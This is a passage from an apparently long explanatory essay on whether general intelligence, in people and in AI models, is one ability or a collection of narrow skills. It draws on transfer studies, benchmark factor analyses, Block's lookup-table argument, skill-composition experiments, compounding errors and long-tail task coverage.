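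Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet later pooled the results of modern training studies in several meta-analyses. Far transfer occurs when training in one skill improves another that seems to have little in common with it. The gains below are in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, and a gain of 0.12 only to about the 55th.

| Training | Average gain on distant skills | Complication |
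| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess lessons (2016) | 0.34 | Almost no study gave the comparison group another new activity |
| Music lessons (2017) | 0.16 | Better-designed studies found smaller gains |
| Working-memory exercises, children (2017) | 0.12 | The gain on other memory tasks was 0.46 |

The complication in the chess row is serious because children given an exciting new activity and extra attention may do better for a while whatever the activity is. John Jerrim and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools and found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and other colleagues combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training. After they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results, far transfer was about zero. When Sala and Gobet reanalysed the music studies in 2020, the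 gain was also about zero in those with good designs.

Schooling is a partial exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. But a year of school teaches many things at once, including some that resemble the tests, and earlier work by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary suggested that education improves specific skills rather than g. Mutualism could still be right if abilities reinforce each other slowly over a childhood, because a few weeks of memory exercises would probably not show that effect. But the evidence is largely against the idea that any hard mental exercise strengthens the mind for every purpose.

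### Learning with help

A child whose chess practice doesn't improve her arithmetic can still learn arithmetic. Transfer studies measure whether practice at A raises someone's score on B without any teaching in B, whereas human flexibility concerns how quickly people learn B once they need it. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz drew this distinction in 1999. They argued that transfer tests miss how earlier learning prepares people to learn more, because people taking the tests can't use books, consult colleagues or try again.

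In an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people were asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people found it unaided. About 30% found it if they had first read a story about a general who sends small groups of soldiers down several roads to attack a fortress, and about 75% did if the experimenter also mentioned that the story might help. So most of the people who could use the story didn't notice that it applied until someone told them.

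Krakauer argues more broadly that much of human ability comes from outside the individual brain. Mathematics, writing and science all appeared after the brain had stopped evolving substantially, he says, so they must come from accumulated symbols, institutions and tools. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* similarly treats cooperation as the foundation of human intelligence. It adds that AI systems "process information in isolation", which is harder to accept now that many search the web and work in groups.

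At any one moment, a person's skills are rather narrow. Most accountants can't land a plane, speak Finnish or set a broken bone, though an accountant could probably learn any of these with a teacher and enough time. People share the ability to learn skills from instruction, but the evidence doesn't settle whether this ability depends on one mechanism or on many working together. Whether narrow skills are enough depends less on the number of mechanisms than on whether the collection includes this ability. A fair comparison would also let the machine use a manual and a calculator if the accountant can.

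### Scoring machines on ten human abilities

The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of studying which of people's test scores go together. The theory puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow ones below those. The paper adapts the tests that psychologists give people, and marks each broad ability out of 10:

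| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose 30 points in about two years, but none of the rise came from long-term memory or speed. The latest model the paper scores is GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the table is more useful as an example of an uneven profile than as a description of current systems.

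Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a model's strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. A model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a project if its user pastes in all the documents each time. They call this a "capability contortion" and say that it comes to require a lot of computation and eventually fails on work that takes days or weeks. Similarly, a search tool can supply a fact that the model would otherwise make up, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience.

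A system could fail both parts of the test that measure learning most directly and still score 89% by being perfect at everything else, which most readers would take to mean it was close to general intelligence. One of these parts, worth 10 points, is long-term memory storage, with tasks such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. The other, worth one point, is adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored zero on both. The paper acknowledges that a system that scored 90% with no memory storage would be severely limited, and recommends publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

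A list of abilities also leaves out how well they work together. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory at the same time, and GPT-5 scored 6, 4 and 4 out of 10 on those. The test deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialist know-how, so it doesn't predict which jobs a system could do. Its ten headings come from patterns among people. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark results don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test for all of them.

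### Do AI models have a g of their own?

Researchers have looked for Spearman's pattern among AI models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models from a public repository on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, well above the usual figure for people.

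Some of that gap comes from the tests. A typical test in the study had 300 questions, and a model doesn't get tired or bored, so its scores contain less noise than a person's. With only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce higher correlations. Larger models also did better on all the tests.

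The study makes it harder to apply human categories of ability to machines. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four groups of abilities, based on the theory behind *A Definition of AGI*. They found only one group below the general factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading, though they admit that their reasoning tests were not very good. They call their result general ability rather than intelligence, because the models may have something more like expertise. *Defining Intelligence*, by Gignac and Eva Szodorai, explains that if developers train models on material close to the tests, high scores reflect achievement, as they would for a pupil who had practised last year's exam papers.

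Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found much the same with 15 newer benchmarks. The median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 when the benchmarks were of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 when they were of different kinds. But Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and that the newer models are better at almost everything.

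Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the general improvement from year to year. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the common component accounted for 90% of the differences before this adjustment and still accounted for 77% after it. The common component's share also fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months, which he attributes to companies starting to specialise. He may be right, but each group had only seven models.

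Krakauer also reports that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the common component, which he interprets as a trade-off between skills. Much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the common component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and if one is high, others must be low. If the leftover scores had the same spread on every benchmark, their average correlation would be −0.25 even without any trade-off, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports.

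Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for a common factor, if it is real. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, and models get better at all of them because developers work on all of them. Both worlds would produce about the same scores. Suppose three companies have small, medium and large budgets, and each divides its money equally between separate teams for coding, translation and mathematics. The companies will rank in order of budget in all three subjects, so their scores will correlate even though no team's work helps another's.

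The same analysis shows a weak second pattern that favours the contingent view. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general level on tasks that involve using a computer or taking many steps, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. This matches what Anthropic was known to be working on. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't put much weight on it. If the contingent view is right, developers can still keep adding skills, but they have to invest in each one.

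So a common factor in AI scores doesn't show that models have more than a collection of narrow skills, just as g doesn't show this for people. Useful evidence would come from training a model on one task and checking how its performance on others changes, as Thorndike and Woodworth did with people.

### If no person is universal, are current models already general?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks think that critics ask more of machines than of people. As Erika Johnson reports for the University of California San Diego, they argue that general intelligence can't require perfection or the ability to do every mental task, because no individual has either. It also can't require a human kind of mind or superhuman results. It does require competence across many subjects, with depth in each, and we judge that in other people by what they say and do. Current models converse well enough to pass as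 human, and they win olympiad medals and solve doctoral-level problems. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

Their point about universality is sound, and it means that failing at some task doesn't show a model isn't general. But good answers may not be evidence of the same thing in a model as in a person. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says they aren't, because we already know that models produce their answers by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, and he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. That standard seems too strict, because it would imply that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely.

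Tim Maudlin gives a better reply in the discussion at Daily Nous. Besides his look-up table, he offers an argument about evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but she should stop relying on that if she learns that a nearby factory makes convincing wax apples. Similarly, good answers from a person are strong evidence of intelligence because we know roughly what other abilities come with them. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation and learn the way to a new office. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 out of 10 for storing new memories, so its success at one task is much weaker evidence of its other abilities. For the same reason, Quattrociocchi and colleagues refuse to treat benchmark results as evidence of flexibility.

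Chen and his co-authors could answer that some people have profiles like this too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he had an above-average IQ and could hold a sensible conversation. Most people would agree that he was generally intelligent, so Chen and his co-authors may well be right that a model without lasting memory can be intelligent too, though Molaison could not have learned new facts such as which customers pay late.

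## Could a long enough list of skills cover every task?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a list containing a sensible reply to everything a person could type to it in an hour. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers going through all of them and recording each one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

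When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It can go on like this for the full hour, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and makes brilliant moves by copying each one's moves against the other.

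Someone who only wants the work done could accept all this and Maudlin's point about the look-up table. The size of the list should worry them more. Block estimated it himself. He started from a figure of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour. That gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair defence of his argument, but getting the work done requires a machine that can be built.

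### A table for adding numbers

A list of every possible case becomes too large to store even for tasks much easier than conversation. Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), imagines a person who can't add but has to give the total of twenty ten-digit numbers. She could look it up in a book with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty. The entry for the twentieth number gives the total.

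The book needs an entry for every possible list, which makes (10^10)^20, or 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. (The usual estimate is nearer 10^80 atoms, so each would have to hold even more.) A partial book would hardly help, because one with 10^20 entries, about the most anyone could store when he was writing, would cover only one in every 10^180 possible lists.

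That last figure assumes that every list is equally likely, but a table works to the extent that requests repeat. If a shop kept adding up the same fifty orders, a table with fifty entries would cover them all. What Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017) calls an engineering strategy also relies on the hope that requests will repeat. It handles the most common cases first and stops at, say, 99.9%.

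Levesque's second book is more like a pamphlet. It contains a 100-entry table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left. To add 47, 38 and 29, the person looks up 7 + 8 and gets 15, then adds 9 and gets 24. She writes down 4 and carries 2. In the next column she adds 2, 4, 3 and 2 and gets 11, so the answer is 114. She can do this even though she has never seen this list of numbers before and the pamphlet has no entry for it.

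Levesque also describes books in between, which look up more digits at a time:

| Method | Entries in the table | Look-ups for one list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store every answer | 10^200 | 1 |
| Add ten digits at a time | 10^20 | About 20, plus more for the carries |
| Add two digits at a time | 10,000 | 300 |
| Add one digit at a time | 100 | 600 |

The last figure comes from Levesque's instructions, which use three look-ups to add one digit to the running total, so adding twenty ten-digit numbers takes 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 look-ups. He argues that someone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, partly because one more page would make it work for lists of any length. Whether or not he is right about that, 100 stored facts and a few instructions replace 10^200 separate answers.

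### Conversation by memory alone

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine like Block's could keep up a conversation, on assumptions that strongly favour the machine. He counts five bits of information per word and 200 words a minute, or about 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He allows the machine to store one bit in every cube with sides of one Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, throughout a sphere the size of the universe.

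Such a memory holds about 2^610 bits, and 610 divided by 16.7 is 36.6, so it would run out after 36.6 seconds. Making the sphere ten times wider adds only 0.6 seconds. Most of the memory would also be too far away for its signals to arrive in time, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A device one mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. In a 2015 summary of the argument, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber writes that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

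McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, agrees that nobody could build the table-lookup machine. He calculates that an hour-long test with about fifty exchanges, and up to 85 words in each of the judge's messages, would require a table with more than 10^17,000 entries. But he disputes the comparison with a toaster. If researchers one day wrote a program that modeled Aunt Bertha's mind, a mechanical procedure could in principle unroll it into a table of everything it would say during the test, much as programmers already transform programs to make them run faster. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with beliefs should credit the table with them too.

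Block could answer that a recording of a pianist can't play the piano. But who is right matters little to whether skills are enough. On either account, a team of writers or a model of Aunt Bertha had to work out a sensible reply to every possible remark before the table could exist. Building Block's machine therefore still requires a broad ability to converse, used in advance to produce more replies than the universe could store.

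McDermott also considers ways to shrink the table. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The full table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer could instead save the name in a labelled slot and use one branch for all of them. McDermott forbids this because a program with enough such devices is no longer a table, and designing it is ordinary AI research. Someone who wants a finite set of skills to cover many tasks has no reason to forbid it. Like the rule for carrying digits, the slot is useful because it works with so many other things.

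### How much combining could add

Composition means combining known skills to do a task that none of them does alone. The possible gain is very large. Here is how many different sets one can draw from 1,000 skills, and from 100:

| Skills used together | From 1,000 skills | From 100 skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 4,950 |
| 3 | About 166 million | 161,700 |
| 5 | About 8.25 trillion | About 75 million |

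If training a system on one set of five skills took a second, training it on all 8.25 trillion sets would take about 260,000 years. A system that handled most of them would have to do so without training on them. By this count, a system that can freely combine 100 skills could do far more than one that has 1,000 skills but can't combine them.

These counts are a poor measure of coverage. Most sets of five skills are useless, since no single task requires someone to, say, translate Finnish, tune a piano, prune roses, check a tax return and land a plane. On the other hand, the same five skills may do several different jobs when used in different orders, which the table doesn't account for. Combining skills also can't supply one that is missing. A cook who can chop, boil and fry but has no way to heat food in dry air can't bake a loaf with any combination of those three skills.

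Combining skills can also make new ones easier to learn. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) treats skills as building blocks for more complex skills. In its example, a newborn has almost no chance of working out how to get to an airport by trial and error, but a child who can already walk and open doors has far fewer possibilities to search through, even though her parents taught her those skills with no airport in mind. The paper sets out a research plan and uses the child as an illustration, so it doesn't provide evidence that learning works this way.

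### Do language models combine skills?

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a theoretical reason to expect language models to combine skills in unfamiliar ways. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a few skills at random, such as irony or arithmetic. Making a model ten times larger, with more data to match, roughly halves its avoidable errors in predicting text. If skills mix at random, the improvement can't be confined to familiar combinations, because most combinations are rare or absent in the training data. They conclude that the larger model should handle sets of 2k skills about as well as the smaller one handled sets of k. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of random mixing. In real writing some skills constantly appear together and others almost never do, so the theory needed a test.

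Arora, Goyal and other colleagues built such a test, called Skill-Mix, the same year. They listed 101 skills, mostly devices of language and reasoning, and 100 topics. Each prompt combines k randomly chosen skills with a random topic, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. In one example the topic is duelling, and the skills are metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and arguing from what is usually true of a group. In the resulting text, a duellist says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground, infers that his famous opponent is nimble because most famous duellists are, and blames any defeat on the uneven field.

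Most models in the study could combine only two or three skills at once, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and pairing each with one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion combinations. The researchers argued that the combinations GPT-4 succeeded at could not all have appeared in its training data. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Haoyu Zhao and colleagues trained two smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. Both got better at combining four and five, and also at combining skills kept out of the training texts.

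These results support the idea that skills combine, though language models did the grading. Skill-Mix is also an easy test of combination, because a metaphor in one sentence rarely depends on getting the syllogism in the next one right.

Models did much worse on tasks in which each step depends on the last. Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested models on logic puzzles, multiplication and choosing the best numbers from a list under a constraint. When asked for an answer directly, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right but only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers, although the longer problems just need more of the same operations. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplication problems, and it did almost perfectly on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. When a model did get a hard problem right, parts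 of the calculation had often appeared in its training data. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching familiar fragments without learning the procedure.

That finding was about particular models and ways of training them. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (who made the calculation about memory) trained GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model, on multiplication with all the working shown, then gradually removed the working. It learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, whereas ordinary training failed beyond four digits. The parts of the task were the same in both cases, but the model learned to put them together in a different way.

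### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the original models eventually solved more problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries. Given 256 tries, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once. Training might raise its success on the first try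 to 80% without teaching it anything it couldn't already do. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding answers they could already produce.

It is hard to tell which skills a large model has already learned, so Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented skills that no model could have encountered in training. The skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* are functions that alter strings of letters and have meaningless names. One function might reverse a string, and another might repeat its last letter. The researchers first trained a model on each function separately, with the definition shown. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that apply one function to the output of another.

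The model then solved problems with three or more nested functions, though its accuracy fell as the nesting got deeper. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems. The model's ability to combine functions also carried over to a number puzzle, provided it already knew the puzzle's basic operations. Yuan and colleagues think the earlier study reached a gloomier conclusion partly because the original models could already solve its problems with enough tries.

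*From Atomic to Composite*, by Sitao Cheng and colleagues (2025), supports them. Its questions were about invented people, and each required one fact that the model had memorised and another from the text supplied with the question. Models that learned only from worked examples of these combined questions scored 90% on familiar kinds and 18% on unfamiliar ones. Models generalised much better after reinforcement learning, but only if they had first mastered each half of the task separately.

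Results in mathematics are more mixed. For the OMEGA benchmark, Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on two kinds of problem separately, then tested them on problems that needed the methods from both. Reinforcement learning helped a lot with harder versions of familiar problems, much less with the combined ones, and hardly at all with problems that needed a new approach.

Even when models can combine skills, they do it better in some arrangements than others. Simon Park, Simran Kaur and Sanjeev Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8, the player can make 34 as (8 × 5) − (3 × 2), which splits into two independent halves, or 86 as 2 × (3 + (8 × 5)), where each operation depends on the result of the one inside it. After reinforcement learning, models could handle longer puzzles and arrangements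 they had not practised. But they learned balanced arrangements, like the first, sooner, and they stayed unreliable when they had to write the first number before working out the rest.

The successful experiments rewarded models for combining skills, whereas OMEGA taught the skills separately and tested whether the models would combine them. This pattern comes from a handful of studies of fairly small models, and the tasks differ in other ways too. If the pattern holds up, combining skills is itself learned, and adding more skills to a list won't provide it. The ability also seems fairly broad, since practice at combining string functions helped with a number puzzle.

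### Errors compound

If each step in a twenty-step chain works 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the chain succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

Replacing a large table with a small set of skills that combine creates more chances for error. A person using Levesque's impossible book follows one chain of page turns and copies out the answer, whereas a person using the pamphlet makes 600 look-ups. If she had a 98% chance of getting each look-up right, she would reach the correct total about once in 184,000 attempts. At 99.99%, she would succeed about 94% of the time. Skills that a system combines must therefore be much more reliable than skills it uses one at a time.

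Repeating each step and comparing the answers can prevent many errors. Suppose a system attempts each of the twenty steps three times and takes the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, each step is right 99.88% of the time and the chain succeeds about 98% of the time, up from 67%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with twenty discs. They used separate model calls for each move and collected answers until one was far enough ahead of the others, and the system finished without a mistake.

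The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy and every step was small and had one right answer. Voting also doesn't help when all the attempts contain the same error. If an assistant has misunderstood which customer an invoice is for, it will probably name the same wrong customer all three times it is asked.

Errors may also make further errors more likely, in which case the simple formula is too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, leaving them only to keep a running total over many turns. Models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. Sinha and colleagues also found that small gains in accuracy on a single step can greatly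 lengthen the task a model can complete. The formula gives the same result. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the number of steps a chain can have before its chance of success falls below half, from about 34 to about 69.

### Who chooses the skill?

A dispatcher is whatever picks the right skills for each task. One argument against relying on a list of skills extends Fodor's objection to massive modularity. It holds that a dispatcher that can handle every new case already has the generality the list was supposed to replace.

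The argument is too strong, because choosing a skill can be much easier than having it. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with a broken wrist to the right department without being able to set a bone. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Isaac Ong and colleagues trained small programs to decide whether a question should go to an expensive model or a cheap one. In some tests this cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality, although the programs could not have answered the questions themselves. A dispatcher also doesn't have to be right about everything, because it can send unfamiliar requests to a person, though it may fail to identify them.

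Some systems could manage without a dispatcher by trying every skill and keeping whatever works. With 1,000 skills and a reliable way to check the result, this takes at most 1,000 attempts. But if a task needs five skills in the right order, there are 1,000^5, or 10^15, sequences to try, which would take about 32 years at a million per second. Most office tasks also have no automatic check, so a person would have to judge each result, for example by reading a letter to see whether it is good.

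So the argument applies mainly to new tasks, where somebody has to work out the steps, and has little force when a request is of a familiar kind that one skill can handle. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that a general system must create its own set of possible moves, because if people have already written down the set, they have done the hardest part. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are missing.

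A program that can only place dominoes could try one arrangement after another, though even a full board can be covered in over 12 million ways. No arrangement will cover the damaged board, because each domino covers one black square and one white one. The two missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same reasoning works for larger boards, whereas a search would have to start again for each one. No sequence of domino placements amounts to counting the colours, and even a system that could count them would still need to see that counting was relevant.

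Roitblat claims that current models can't switch to a new approach like this unless their designers built in both approaches, and that they can't solve such problems unless somebody has already published the answer. He has no experiment behind this opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the olympiad medals that Chen and his co-authors cite, since olympiads set new problems every year. Whether or not today's models can do it, his example shows well what a dispatcher would have to do in the hard cases.

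Researchers building systems to handle requests that need several steps have often used a broad model as the dispatcher. In *HuggingGPT* (2023), Yongliang Shen and colleagues connected ChatGPT to a library of specialised models for images, speech and other tasks. ChatGPT read the request, split it into steps, chose a model for each from written descriptions and combined the results. The specialised models could be as narrow as one liked because ChatGPT, the most general component in the system, did the planning. This is only one design, and it doesn't prove that a narrower planner would fail.

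The office's first customs declaration has the same structure. A firm might already have separate tools for translating a description of the goods, finding a figure in a table and filling in a form. A dispatcher that only sorts requests into known kinds would probably send the job to the form-filling tool, which could not work out what to put in the boxes. A dispatcher that could read the customs guidance, work out which tools to use in which order and notice when a result looked wrong could complete the declaration. It would be doing what assistant Y does and X can't, so its ability would not be a narrow skill, even if it couldn't translate or learn every computable task.

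## How much of the work people meet is rare?

The case for narrow skills depends on how much of people's work is made up of rare tasks, taken together. A firm that gets one unfamiliar form a year can leave it to a person, but a firm that gets unfamiliar requests every hour needs either a system that can work them out or a person standing by.

### How quickly frequency falls

Suppose there are a million types of task, ranked from most to least common, and each type's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The tenth most common type then comes up a tenth as often as the most common. Words in English text roughly follow this pattern, called Zipf's law.

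To find the coverage of the top 1,000 types, add 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/1,000, and divide by the same sum carried on to 1/1,000,000. The first sum is about 7.49 and the second about 14.39, so the coverage is 52%. Here are the results for this and two steeper distributions:

| Frequency proportional to | Top 1,000 types | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/rank | 52% | 68% | 84% |
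| 1/rank^1.3 | 91% | 96% | 98.6% |
| 1/rank² | 99.94% | 99.99% | Over 99.999% |

If the frequency with which a skill is needed is proportional to 1/rank, every tenfold increase in the number of skills covers another 16 percentage points of the work. Going from 1,000 skills to 10,000 takes 9,000 new ones, and the next 16 points take another 90,000. Covering 99% of the work would take about 866,000 of the million skills. If the frequency is proportional to 1/rank² instead, about 60 skills would be enough for 99%.

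The total number of types also matters much more when the tail is heavy. If there were a billion types and frequency fell as 1/rank, the 1,000 most common would cover only 35%. With 1/rank², the extra types would make almost no difference.

Nobody has measured this distribution for work in general. The steepest distribution seems unlikely for most jobs, since its most common task makes up 61% of all requests. Web searches give some evidence of a heavy tail. Google has said for years that about 15% of each day's searches are ones it has never received before, although a new search is often a familiar question in new words.

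Any count of tasks also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. "Summarise a document" could be one type, or hundreds if leases, medical records and wills count separately. Splitting it makes the tail of rare types longer without changing anyone's work. A sensible rule for judging coverage is to count two requests as the same type if a system that can do one can nearly always do the other. Under that rule, the length of the tail depends partly on the system, and it is shorter for a system that combines its skills well.

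### From tasks to whole jobs

At 99% coverage, a job made up of 100 independent tasks falls entirely within the list only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% coverage, it does so 90% of the time. At 84% coverage, which takes 100,000 skills in the 1/rank case, a job of just four tasks has about a 50% chance of falling entirely within the list. These figures count only missing skills, so any errors that build up within a task would lower the odds further.

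In real work, unfamiliar tasks often arrive together rather than independently. In an extreme case, one job in a hundred might consist entirely of unfamiliar tasks while the other 99 contain none. The system still covers 99% of tasks, but it can now finish 99% of the jobs.

A system that recognises an unfamiliar task and asks for help also does much better. Suppose it has 99% coverage and hands nine in ten of the unfamiliar tasks to a person. Only one task in a thousand then fails without warning, so the system gets through 100 tasks without such a failure about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it never asks for help. This takes the person's time, some of it wasted on false alarms. If the system also hands over 2% of the tasks it could have done, the person gets about three requests per 100 tasks, two of them unnecessary.

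### Estimating the unseen share from a log

A firm can estimate how much of its work is missing from its list without knowing what the missing tasks are. Suppose it logs 10,000 tasks and finds 300 whose type appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next task will be of an unseen type is about 300/10,000, or 3%. Alan Turing devised the idea while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

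To see why it works, suppose we remove one task at random from the log. There is a 3% chance that it is one of the 300 whose type doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next task to arrive is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its type is new is also about 3%.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used the same kind of reasoning on Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, and 14,376 different words appear in them exactly once, so about 1.6% of the words in any newly found work should be new. In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found a poem of 429 words by Shakespeare. The estimate predicts seven new words, and the poem has nine. (Scholars still doubt that Shakespeare wrote it, and the match only shows that the number of new words is no reason to.)

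A firm's task log can also help show which row of the table fits the firm. After 10,000 tasks, about 47% of further tasks would be of an unseen type if task frequency falls as 1/rank, 11% if it falls as 1/rank^1.3, and 0.7% if it falls as 1/rank². A firm that finds 3% is between the last two.

The estimate assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the logged ones, so it is no use to a firm whose tasks are about to change, for example because it is starting to export. It also gives only the share of tasks that will be new, and a mistake on one of them might be far more serious than mistakes on all the others. And the system may be unable to do a type of task even if that type has already appeared in the log.

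### Do neural networks learn the common skills first?

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neural networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. In this model, knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. The model is meant to explain why a network's average error falls smoothly as it grows, although particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

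The calculation is the same as the one for coverage. If the usefulness of quanta falls as 1/rank^(1+α), a network that has learned the first n quanta still fails in a share of cases roughly proportional to 1/n^α. Each new quantum abruptly removes one kind of failure, but the later quanta are needed so rarely that each one barely changes the average, and the overall curve looks smooth.

They tested this on an artificial problem with hundreds of tasks. In each task, the network received a string of ones and zeros and had to compute whether certain positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The network's error on each task stayed near chance level and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for common tasks, but the average error over all tasks fell smoothly.

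Real language is harder to divide into skills. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small language model's predictions by how each would change the model's internal settings during training. Some groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell very roughly as 1/rank^1.24, but the method is noisy, and other grouping choices could give a different exponent.

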